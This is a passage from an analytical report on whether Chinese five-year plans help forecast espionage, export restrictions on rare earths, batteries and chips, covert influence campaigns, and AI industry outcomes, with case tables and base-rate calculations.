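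China wanted foreign chip technology in all of these cases, but only some involved espionage. A government that can buy a company or hire its engineers may not need to steal the technology it has designated as strategic. Theft becomes more attractive as other governments block purchases and exports, so forecasters should probably raise the odds of espionage for technologies that are both designated and under foreign export controls. The Strategist commentator reasons the same way, but nobody has tested this reasoning against past cases.

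Forecasters can use China's 15th Five-Year Plan to test whether plans predict espionage, if they write the questions now. PolySwarm, a security firm, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese hackers will concentrate on countries that lead in the plan's technologies, including the United States, Taiwan, Japan, Germany and South Korea. These countries were already obvious targets, so this is a weak test. Forecasters could instead ask whether one annual report, such as CrowdStrike's, will show Chinese intrusions growing faster at chip companies than at logistics companies by 2030.

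A forecast of theft that becomes public can start from the ten semiconductor incidents in 30 years that Kao and Tadepalli list. At a steady rate, the chance of at least one new case in a given year would be about 28%. The true figure is probably higher now because the United States prosecutes more of these cases than it did in the 1990s, and technology companies, whose AI is now also a target, watch their networks more closely.

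## Forecasting export restrictions: rare earths, batteries and official warnings

Most export restrictions are public, unlike espionage, so forecasts of them should be easier to score than forecasts of the other three state actions. But people still disagree about whether China restricted exports at all in the case that made its dominance of rare earths famous.

### The argument over 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals whose uses include the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. By 2010 China made 97% of the world's basic rare-earth oxides, according to *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015). That September a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese coast guard ship near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later Japanese buyers began reporting that their rare earths were stuck in Chinese ports.

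*Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes a survey that Japan's trade ministry ran in October. Of the 66 firms that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported trouble. Some said Chinese customs had refused their licences, and others said officials were holding their goods at the port. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites a Japanese newspaper report that customs officials had told an executive to stop exports until the 29th. Australian, Canadian and Chinese firms also confirmed the suspension.

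Chinese officials denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars think they were telling the truth. Evenett and Fritz (2023), in *The Scramble for Critical Raw Materials*, a report for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, found no evidence of an embargo in United Nations trade data. In July 2010, before the collision, China's commerce ministry had also cut the export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, so buyers would have run short even without an embargo. Vekasi adds that Japanese companies and officials had reason to exaggerate.

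An informal stoppage probably happened, since firms from several countries reported it. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) says it lasted nearly two months, which may be too short to stand out in trade totals if exporters shipped more afterwards. A forecasting question about the stoppage would have resolved as no if it required an official notice or relied on Evenett and Fritz's data, and as yes if it relied on the survey.

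### Quotas, the WTO and a new law

China capped rare-earth exports from 2005. It cut the quota by less than 10% a year at first, then by almost 40% in 2010. Chinese exporters undermined the quotas with the same tricks they used to get around other countries' trade barriers. Beattie credits markets at least as much as trade law for defeating the quotas.

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization in March 2012. China argued that the quotas protected its environment and conserved a scarce resource. The WTO rejected this defence in 2014, and China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015.

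In October 2020 China's legislature passed an Export Control Law, which took effect that December. The law gave officials a single system for licensing dual-use goods. It lets them control a new item temporarily for up to two years, and Article 48 allows them to retaliate against countries that abuse export controls against China. Officials first used the law on a major mineral 31 months after it took effect.

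### From gallium to rare earths

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. Three days earlier the Netherlands had published limits on exports of chipmaking machines. On 20 October 2023 China added graphite, which battery makers use for anodes, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. China added antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants, in August 2024 without an obvious trigger.

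China's replies then became faster and harsher. On 3 December 2024, a day after new American chip rules, China largely banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 4 February 2025, the day a new American tariff took effect, it required export licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced much broader tariffs, it did the same for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that high-performance magnets need.

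China announced its broadest export restrictions on 9 October 2025. It added five more rare earths, some foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, battery goods and industrial diamonds. Ten days earlier the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and in November China suspended the October restrictions for a year, along with the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

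Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China extended each by two months. It announced the first extension on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. It announced the second on 24 November, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The table shows where the rules stood in early December 2026.

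| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, whatever the destination (2023–24) | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
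| Licences for tungsten and four other metals (February 2025) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Six notices on further rare earths, batteries and superhard materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports for Japanese military use, and to 40 named Japanese organisations (2026) | In force |

The suspensions therefore restored much less than a headline about a truce would suggest. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) also points out that the October notices have only ever covered specified products and technical help, not every battery or mineral.

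Licensing rules are a poor guide to how much China ships. Evenett (2026) found in *Divide and Rule?* that in the six months after the Trump–Xi deal China exported more rare-earth magnets than in the same months of any of the previous four years, though it distributed them unevenly among its trading partners. A forecaster who predicted in early 2025 that controls would tighten would have been right, but one who predicted that magnet exports would fall would have been wrong.

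### Japan again

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China first responded with protests, patrols, a halt to group tourism and a ban on Japanese seafood, according to Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan*. On 6 January 2026, about two months after the remarks, China banned exports of dual-use goods that could strengthen Japan's military. In late June it raised the number of Japanese organisations barred from receiving such goods to 40.

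Customs data showed that shipments had stopped before any rule appeared. According to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), China last shipped dysprosium or terbium to Japan in October 2025, just before Takaichi spoke. A forecaster who checked the monthly figures would have seen zeros for November and December. Because these metals ship in small quantities, two months without shipments are weak evidence of a restriction, but they were better evidence than anything officials had published by then.

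The stoppage was also selective. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that exports of germanium and graphite to Japan had not changed much by May, although both are on the control list. Exports of light rare earths, which are not on the list, also continued. In October 2026 China's foreign ministry was still defending the controls.

### Batteries

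China's battery restrictions developed similarly, but with more notice. In October 2023 China introduced export licences for graphite, its first restriction on materials for batteries, an industry that planners had long favoured.

Next, on 2 January 2025, the commerce ministry published a draft adding methods for making battery cathodes to the technology export catalogue, China's official list of technologies whose transfer abroad is banned or needs a licence. The final version came out on 15 July. A forecaster who read the draft had more than six months' warning and could reasonably have put the chance of a final rule within a year at 80% or more.

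The October 2025 package then covered high-performance lithium batteries, cathode materials and synthetic graphite anodes, along with the equipment to make them. Nobody outside the government had seen a draft. China has suspended those rules, but cathode technology still requires a licence because it is in the catalogue. A question about "Chinese battery export controls" therefore needs to specify whether it covers batteries, materials or technology.

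### Chips, where China is the customer

Chinese planners have favoured semiconductors for longer than batteries, yet China has rarely restricted chip exports. It buys most of its advanced chips abroad, so banning chip exports would not hurt the countries it wants to pressure. It can instead stop buying from foreign suppliers.

China did so to Micron, the American memory-chip maker. In December 2022 the United States blacklisted YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of Micron's products, and on 21 May it announced that they had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them. The ban did China fairly little harm, because Korean companies sold similar chips and Chinese companies were starting to.

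The Micron ban is a state action, but not one of the four kinds that forecasters usually look for in planning documents. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that China would not restrict chip exports would have been right, but would have missed the ban, which was China's actual response.

The Nexperia case shows that China's export restrictions depend on control of a production step that buyers cannot quickly replace, rather than on ownership of the technology. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Four days later, China barred the company's Chinese plant from exporting finished chips, just as it had restricted exports of metals. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers around the world needed them and Nexperia packaged most of them in China.

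### Designation, dominance and provocation

These episodes test three predictors. The first is designation, meaning that an official list named the mineral as strategic or protected before the episode. The second is dominance, meaning that China led world supply and had a legal tool ready to restrict it. The third is provocation, meaning a foreign act that China had reason to answer. The table counts a restriction only if it came within three months.

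| Date | Foreign act | Goods | Designated | Dominance and legal tool | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | None | Rare earths | Yes | Yes, quotas | Yes |
| September 2010 | Japan detains a captain | Rare earths | Yes | Yes, quotas | Probably |
| September 2012 | Japan buys disputed islands | Rare earths | Yes | Yes, quotas | No |
| May 2019 | US blacklists Huawei | Rare earths | Yes | Quotas gone, law not passed | No |
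| August 2022 | US House speaker visits Taiwan | Critical minerals | Some | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips | Critical minerals | Some | Yes | No |
| July 2023 | Dutch limits on chip machines | Gallium, germanium | No | Yes | Yes |
| October 2023 | Tighter US chip rules | Graphite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| August 2024 | None obvious | Antimony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2024 | EU tariffs on electric cars | Critical minerals | Some | Yes | Not against the EU |
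| December 2024 | Tighter US chip rules | Gallium, germanium, antimony | Some | Yes | Yes |
| February 2025 | US tariff | Tungsten and four others | Some | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | US tariffs | Seven rare earths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2025 | US widens blacklist | Rare earths, battery goods | Yes | Yes | Yes, then suspended |
| November 2025 | Takaichi's remarks | Rare earths and others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
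| November 2026 | New US AI-related controls | Critical minerals | Some | Yes | None by early December |

China's official list of strategic minerals was a poor guide to which ones it would restrict. Its mineral plan for 2016–2020 named 24 strategic minerals. Between 2023 and 2025 the government put new export controls on ten minerals, counting the rare earths as one. Five of the ten were on the list, and the other five (gallium, germanium, tellurium, bismuth and indium) were not. Even if officials had already added them to an unpublished list, outsiders could not have used it. Most of the listed minerals were false alarms, because planners call a mineral strategic both when China has a lot of it and when China has too little. For example, the list includes oil, iron ore, copper, nickel, cobalt and potash, all of which China imports in large amounts.

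Dominance is a much better predictor, since China was the world's largest producer of all ten controlled minerals. But it isn't sufficient, because China also leads in magnesium, vanadium and fluorspar and put no comparable controls on them in those years. Nor did it tighten restrictions on rare earths in 2012, when Japan bought the disputed islands and Chinese quotas were still in place. The WTO case that Japan had joined six months earlier may have made officials cautious, though that is a guess.

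A foreign provocation mainly helps forecast when a restriction will come. In the seven cases from July 2023 to November 2025 where a provocation led to a restriction, China announced it 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 10 and about 60 days after the foreign act. Officials can hardly choose a metal, define the products and draft a licensing rule in three days, so they probably had the notices ready and were waiting for an occasion.

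China restricted exports in 8 of the 12 completed cases that combined a provocation with dominance and a legal tool. Since the Export Control Law took effect, it has done so in 7 of 10, or 70%. By comparison, China announced a new mineral restriction in 8 of the 23 quarters from the start of 2021 to September 2026, or 35%. Provocation therefore seems to double the chance of a restriction.

That estimate is probably too high, because restrictions draw attention to the provocations that preceded them. The United States has blacklisted Chinese companies many times, including YMTC, without China restricting minerals in response. Nobody has published a complete list of provocations, but if the table is missing eight unanswered ones since 2021, the rate falls to 7 of 18, or 39%, and almost all of the advantage disappears.

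In the latest case, The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports that new American controls related to AI led Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to halt some shipments to China, and that China's foreign ministry had threatened countermeasures. China then extended its suspension of the mineral ban. The three-month window is still open, but the presidents had met the week before and planned to meet again in December, which gave both sides a reason to wait. A scheduled summit may be a better guide to the next few weeks than dominance or provocation.

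### The ladder of warnings

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, studied how well explicit threats in official texts predicted the use of military force. They found that Chinese warnings escalate in two ways, through the rank of the speaker and the strength of the words.

The rank of the source of a Chinese warning matters more than its wording. A foreign ministry spokesman's remark ranks below a formal ministry statement, which ranks below a government statement. Among newspapers, only the People's Daily publishes commentary that counts, and only some of its articles do. Editorials rank highest among those it still prints regularly, followed by "commentator" articles. Signed articles don't represent the leadership. Godwin and Miller warn that the threatening phrases used in high-ranking statements often appear in low-ranking articles too, where they mean much less.

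China's official warnings range from "playing with fire", through "China's forbearance has limits", to statements that China has no choice but to strike back. The warnings escalated step by step before China attacked Vietnam on 17 February 1979.

| Date | Source | Message | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1978 | Foreign ministry protest | Vietnam should not mistake restraint for weakness | 102 |
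| 10 November | People's Daily editorial | "How far will you go?" | 99 |
| 13 December | Foreign ministry protest | China's forbearance has a limit | 66 |
| 25 December | People's Daily editorial | Vietnam should not complain later that it had no clear warning | 54 |

Godwin and Miller name nine crises in which China used its ladder of official warnings. It went on to fight in four of them, over Korea, India, the Soviet border and Vietnam. It did not fight in the other five, although it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. A forecaster who knew only that the warnings had started could therefore put the chance of fighting at about 44%.

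Warnings are meant to make the other side back down, and Godwin and Miller credit China's with success over the American war in Vietnam and over Taiwan in 1991, so the five cases without a war aren't all bluffs. A threat that works looks like a false alarm in a forecaster's records. The absence of warnings may be more useful to a forecaster, since China gave them before every major use of force in the study.

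### The warning of May 2019

On 29 May 2019, two weeks after the United States blacklisted Huawei, the People's Daily published a commentary suggesting that China could use rare earths as a weapon in the trade war. Xi had visited a rare-earth plant nine days earlier. The commentary ended, "Don't say we didn't warn you!" *Don't say we didn't warn you* (2019), a news report from that day, notes that the newspaper had used the phrase before China's wars with India and Vietnam.

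By Godwin and Miller's rules the warning was a weak signal, because the paper ran it under a pen name, and a signed article ranks below the lowest rung of the ladder. The phrase had also lost some of its force, since Chinese media had recently used it several times with no severe action afterwards, according to an analyst cited by The China Project. But the Chinese planning agency had just made a similar statement, and Argus Media thought it very unlikely that the paper had published the piece without official approval.

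Within a year, China had put no new restriction on rare-earth exports. Within six years, by 29 May 2025, it had done the following:

- passed the Export Control Law
- required licences for gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony and five other metals
- banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets
- largely banned three metals from going to the United States
- required licences for seven rare earths, five years and ten months after the warning.

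An 80% forecast of a rare-earth restriction within one year would have a Brier score of 0.64, which is very poor. The same forecast for six years would score 0.04, but a restriction is also much more likely over the longer period. A forecaster who knew only about the 2010 episode might have assumed one restriction every ten years, which gives a 47% chance of at least one in six (1 − 0.9⁶). Even if the 2019 warning was sincere, it may have added little to that figure.

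The article was a better guide to the kind of action than to its date. It named the right goods and the right target, but China had no modern export control law at the time, and officials needed 17 months to get one. A government that makes a threat it can't yet easily carry out may be about to create the legal power it needs, so the draft laws that follow deserve more attention than the threat.

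### What security language adds

China has designated rare earths as a special resource since at least 1991, when the State Council put some of them under protected mining. Because this wording has stayed the same for thirty years, it cannot help predict the month of a restriction.

Chinese export notices cite national security, but only on the day of the restriction, which is too late to help forecast it. The wording also has a legal reason, because WTO rules give governments wide freedom to restrict trade for their security, and China lost a WTO case in 2014 after defending its restrictions on environmental grounds. Officials would probably now use security language for any mineral control, whatever its purpose.

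State media have given little advance notice. FDD (2026), an American think tank, found a hint of the halt in rare-earth exports to Japan in a China Daily article of 7 January, which said officials were considering tighter licensing. The article appeared a day after the dual-use ban and more than two months after the last shipment of dysprosium.

Security language may be more useful for predicting how long a restriction lasts. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* notes that China had mostly presented its earlier controls as replies to trade measures, but tied those on Japan to sovereignty over Taiwan. China suspended the October 2025 package within weeks, after reaching a trade deal, while the controls on Japan were still in place eleven months after they began. Takaichi has refused to withdraw her remarks, so China has had no concession to accept in return for lifting the controls.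 The April 2025 licences are a counterexample, because China introduced them in reply to tariffs and has kept them through every truce.

### Dominance first, restriction later

A government plan might help forecast export bans over the next decade even if it doesn't help forecast them over the next year. Planners may first build an industry until the world depends on it, and leaders may later use that dependence as leverage.

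Rare earths fit this pattern reasonably well. Deng Xiaoping remarked in 1992 that the Middle East had oil and China had rare earths. In 1994 American and Chinese output differed by only 10,000 tons. Less than ten years later China was producing over 80,000 tons and the United States almost nothing. China set its first export quota in 2005, 13 years after Deng's remark. Batteries took about as long. China designated electric vehicles a strategic industry in 2010, then restricted exports of graphite in 2023 and of cathode technology in 2025.

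Several cases don't fit:

- Planners designated chips, airliners and farm machinery, and China never dominated them.
- China dominates gallium and germanium without having planned to. Producers recover them as by-products, gallium from refining aluminium ore and germanium from zinc and coal.
- China leads the world in shipbuilding but hasn't restricted exports of ships, probably because its shipyards need the customers.

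Even for rare earths, the plan was only part of the cause. Vekasi mainly credits low costs and weak environmental rules, and cites state investment as a further factor.

China has mostly restricted inputs that foreign manufacturers need and that make up a small part of its own exports by value. Restricting a finished product would hurt Chinese factories at least as much as foreign buyers. Together with the shipbuilding example, this suggests that forecasters should look for the next restriction among cheap parts, materials and production methods in industries that China has dominated for several years, rather than among the products that planners promote.

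Restricting exports also weakens a country's monopoly, but slowly. After 2010 Japan offered its companies about 42 billion yen to reduce their need for Chinese rare earths, and Schymik and Virananda found that China's restrictions set off a surge of innovation outside China. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from over 90% to around 60% by early 2018. In 2024 it was still 63% for rare-earth metals, according to CSIS. China imports many of its heavy rare earths from Myanmar (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*), so a disruption there could weaken its position faster than Japanese subsidies have.

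With lags of 13 years or more between designation and export restrictions, an industry that first appeared in the 15th plan is unlikely to face restrictions before the late 2030s. For a forecast that ends in 2030, the lists of 2010 and 2015 are more useful. Equipment for making solar panels is an obvious candidate for restriction, since planners designated solar power in 2010 and China now makes most of the world's panels.

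## Forecasting influence campaigns

Influence campaigns, unlike ordinary propaganda, hide who is behind them. An article in China Daily criticising American data centres may serve China's interests, but readers can see who published it. Forecasters have only a handful of public cases in which a covert campaign targeted an industry that planners favour. The best-documented case involves rare earths.

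### How investigators attribute a campaign

Investigators usually start from fake accounts and try to link them to each other, then to a country and finally to a government. In *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Zhang (2022) used the accounts' history. The accounts had smeared a Chinese virologist before they posted about mining, and they reused profile pictures from suspended accounts.

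A company can see more of an influence campaign when the operators use its service. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location to get around OpenAI's block on China, and asked ChatGPT to polish reports on their own work.

Linking the operators to a government is harder. OpenAI judged that one group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients, but it could not identify the other group's employer. Mining Weekly's *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’* reports that Mandiant attributed the rare-earth posts to a "pro-People's Republic of China (PRC) network". Zhang called the same campaign a Communist Party operation. A forecasting question about "a Chinese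 campaign" therefore has to state whether a pro-China network counts when no link to the government has been established.

### Dragonbridge and the rare-earth companies

Dragonbridge is Mandiant's name for a network of thousands of fake accounts it has tracked since June 2019. Earlier campaigns linked to China were mostly political. In 2019, for example, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts that tried to discredit the Hong Kong protest movement, according to fDi Intelligence.

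On 28 June 2022 Mandiant reported that Dragonbridge had begun targeting three companies that compete with China's rare-earth industry. ASPI, which had been investigating separately, published its findings the next day and said it had never before seen the network attack a company for strategic purposes.

| Company | What had just happened | When the network posted |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas (Australia) | The Pentagon had agreed in February 2021 to help fund a plant in Texas, and added $120 million in June 2022 | From about March 2022, and more often after the June contract |
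| Appia (Canada) | It announced a new rare-earth find in Saskatchewan on 1 June 2022 | Later that month |
| USA Rare Earth (United States) | It announced a planned plant in Oklahoma on 9 June 2022 | Later that month |

Some accounts posed as Texans worried about pollution and their health in a public social media group whose members were likely to agree with them, according to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*. The network also amplified real American politicians of both parties who had criticised President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to speed up mineral production.

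Malaysians protested against a Lynas refinery in 2019 out of genuine concern about radioactive waste, although several reviews, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the company followed the rules. The fake accounts reused pictures of those protests alongside photographs of sick people who had no connection to Lynas. In May 2022, one account invited people to a protest that had been scheduled for three years earlier.

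The campaign reached few people. Zhang singled out a Facebook post with 126 likes, and could not tell whether the people who liked it were real. The operators replied within days to every tweet that used the hashtag #Lynas, and sometimes attacked the environmental writer Mark Lynas by mistake. But they got some of their tweets to the top of Twitter's results for searches such as "Lynas pollution", and the user of one investment account told them the allegations were shocking.

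Two months later the posts were still appearing daily. Lynas's chief executive said they had no discernible effect on operations, according to Mining Weekly. The company had just announced a record annual profit of A$541 million.

### Plan, designation or a rival's project

China's 14th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2021, prioritized "high end rare earth functional materials". A forecaster could have used it to pick the right industry about a year before the campaign, but the plan named many other industries too. China's much older designation of rare earths would not have helped predict the timing, because the network had been running for almost three years before it attacked a mining company.

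A rival's new project was a better guide to when a campaign would start. Appia and USA Rare Earth each drew hostile posts within four weeks of an announcement, even though Appia had announced only a discovery, not a plant. But Lynas's first Pentagon agreement came about 13 months before ASPI began tracking the posts, so a forecast of a campaign within three months of that agreement would have been a false alarm.

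Even the evidence for a link to new projects comes from companies that researchers noticed because the network had attacked them. Neither Mandiant nor ASPI lists the comparable Western projects that the network ignored.

### AI and data centres

In June 2022 Mandiant warned that similar campaigns might target companies in other industries of interest to China. Operators turned to AI in late 2025.

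OpenAI named one of the campaigns it found "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X next to links to real news stories about an auction run by an American grid operator. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own posts.

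The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", accused the United States of seeking to dominate technology. The operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked the operators to a set of X accounts that had falsely claimed since late 2025 that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades campaigns by how far they spread, because the posts stayed on one platform and got little or no response.

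The operators of Tech and Tariffs also mentioned rare earths, 5G and "new energy", the category in Chinese plans closest to batteries. OpenAI does not list semiconductors among the operation's themes. Passing mentions like these are much weaker evidence of interest in an industry than the attacks on Lynas, in which the operators targeted a particular company and construction site.

OpenAI connects both the rare-earth and the AI cases to five-year plans. It notes that the false claims about ChatGPT followed the October 2025 meeting at which the Party's leaders recommended making AI a priority in the 15th plan. But OpenAI made this connection after finding the campaigns. Trump also threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods around the time of the meeting, which could explain the timing equally well. Chinese planners had already made AI a national priority in 2017, eight years before these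 campaigns.

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not name the accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for them by searching a database of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement.

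OpenAI had already reported the hashtag, #capacityauction, in June, so the two companies were probably describing the same campaign. A forecaster who counted each announcement as a separate case would overstate how often such campaigns occur. X's announcement, which had 3.2 million views by the start of September, also reached far more people than the campaign did.

### Real opposition and foreign amplification

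Ninety posts that almost nobody read cannot explain how much American opposition to data centres has grown, and Americans have plenty of reasons of their own to oppose them. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reports a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August 2026 in which 61% opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites Heatmap polls in which registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 and 71% were opposed by May 2026.

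Analysts disagree about how much foreign activity surrounds opposition to data centers, partly because they count different things. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that sells threat intelligence, describes coordinated campaigns by Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) reviewed Alethea's examples and found that most were reposts or translations of accurate American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. Much of this material appeared openly in state media, which makes it propaganda rather than a covert campaign. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact.

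Graphika, which also analyses social media, looked for organised foreign campaigns against data centres and found almost none. An analyst there named two exceptions in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. One was a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money.

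The clearest example from another state is a video questioning whether a data centre that the American company Firebird is building in Armenia would ever work. A known covert Russian operation posted it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*. The Kremlin has been putting pressure on Armenia, so a forecaster following that dispute was more likely to expect the video than one reading Russian technology plans.

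American politicians and investors have made much stronger claims. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah, called protest organisers proxies for the Chinese government, then admitted he had no evidence. In June 2026, a House committee asked the FBI to brief it on foreign propaganda. It cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, a figure that covers opposition of every kind.

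In September Trump posted that only China was happy about a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Two days later the Justice Department warned that people acting for a foreign power must register, though the warning did not mention AI (Hampton, 2026, *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*). These statements should raise the odds a forecaster gives to an American official accusing China of running a campaign in 2027, but they should hardly raise the odds that China will run one.

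### Why plans are a weak guide

Industrial themes are a tiny part of what these networks post. The 200 accounts that X singled out were 0.1% of the bot farm. Google disrupted more than 10,000 instances of Dragonbridge activity in the first quarter of 2024, and the network usually posts about divisive American social issues, Taiwan and major news events (Butler, 2024, *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*). Google also removed hundreds of fake news sites, run by four Chinese public relations firms, that covered Taiwan, Xinjiang, the South China Sea and COVID-19 (Alliance for Securing Democracy, *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*). Forecasters should therefore expect an active Chinese network to post about politics.

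The record also depends on which companies investigate and what they can detect. OpenAI can catch only operators who use ChatGPT, and it reported in February 2026 that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI would not see operators who use only those models. When platforms suspend accounts after two or three posts, as X did in January, the accounts' low reach may be due to quick enforcement as well as poor messaging.

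Some of the companies that report influence campaigns also have a stake in the subject. OpenAI was a target of the campaign it exposed and depends on new data centres, as do the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk. AI lobbyists are now seeking "critical infrastructure" status for their industry and more exchange of information with law enforcement, according to *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026). If they succeed, the number of reported campaigns will probably rise, whatever China does.

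Reports also come out months after the posts they describe. The data-centre posts date from January 2026, but OpenAI described them in June and X in August. A question about campaigns in 2027 needs to specify whether the posts or the report must fall within that year.

This record allows only a rough upper bound on lift, because it doesn't list the industries that covert campaigns left alone. The three campaigns targeted two industries, rare earths and AI, and both are on Chinese lists. Those lists cover about 42% of industrial categories, so two industries picked at random would both be on them about 18% of the time (0.42²), and the match could easily be luck.

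Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for tiny samples, adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss. The estimated share of targeted industries that are on the lists is then (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%, which gives a lift of (0.75 / 0.42) / (0.25 / 0.58), or about 4. The true lift is probably lower, because analysts are more likely to notice and report attacks on industries they regard as strategic. A cautious forecaster could defend any lift from 1 to 4 and might use 2.

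Three campaigns in the seven and a half years since Mandiant began tracking Dragonbridge works out to 0.4 a year, or about a 33% chance of at least one new case in a given year (1 − e^−0.4). Two of the three began within a few months of each other around the end of 2025, and more people are now looking for such campaigns, so 50% to 70% is easier to defend for 2027. The base rate for any one industry is low. Dividing the long-run rate evenly among the ten Made in China 2025 sectors gives about 4% a year for each.

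If a Western company in one of those sectors announces a government-backed project that would reduce dependence on China, a forecaster could reasonably raise the 4% estimate for that sector to between 10% and 20% for the following year. That range is a judgement based mainly on three mining companies.

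## China's AI plans: state money and foreign technology

Made in China 2025, released in 2015, had no separate entry for AI. On 20 July 2017, the State Council released a plan for AI alone, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, so forecasters can now check most of it against what happened.

### Scoring the 2017 plan

The table gives the main goals from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The "core" industry is roughly the companies whose business is AI, and the related industries are those that AI drives. The drafters gave no method for counting either.

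| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and uses lead the world | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan |

The 2020 target looked ambitious at the time. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites a market researcher's estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry's size in 2017, so it had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the target. By 2025 the industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) of 26 August, which is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 one. It probably met the 2020 target too, because otherwise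 it would have had to grow by more than 50% a year from 2020 to 2025.

These figures may be inflated, because the government that set the targets also counts the results, and a software company can be counted as an AI company once it adds a chatbot. But the industry would have beaten its 2025 target even if half the reported total came from generous counting. A forecaster who used that target as a best guess would have been too low by a factor of three. For chips, the 70% self-sufficiency goal for 2025 was more than twice the outcome, so forecasters can't correct Chinese targets by adjusting them all in the same direction.

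The technology goals are harder to score. China probably missed the 2020 goal, at least in language models, because OpenAI announced GPT-3 that May and Chinese developers didn't train models of similar size until 2021. It probably met the vague 2025 goal, since Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. The 2030 goal, to become the "primary centre of innovation", is still open because the strongest models overall are still American in late 2026. A bet on that goal would have to name a ranking to settle it.

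### Right industry, wrong companies

China's national AI plan was finished on 8 July 2017, about a month after Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The plan included swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and "cross-media" sensing. Its closest reference to anything like ChatGPT was a line about computing models with natural language understanding at their core. The plan listed so many research topics that at least one was nearly certain to succeed.

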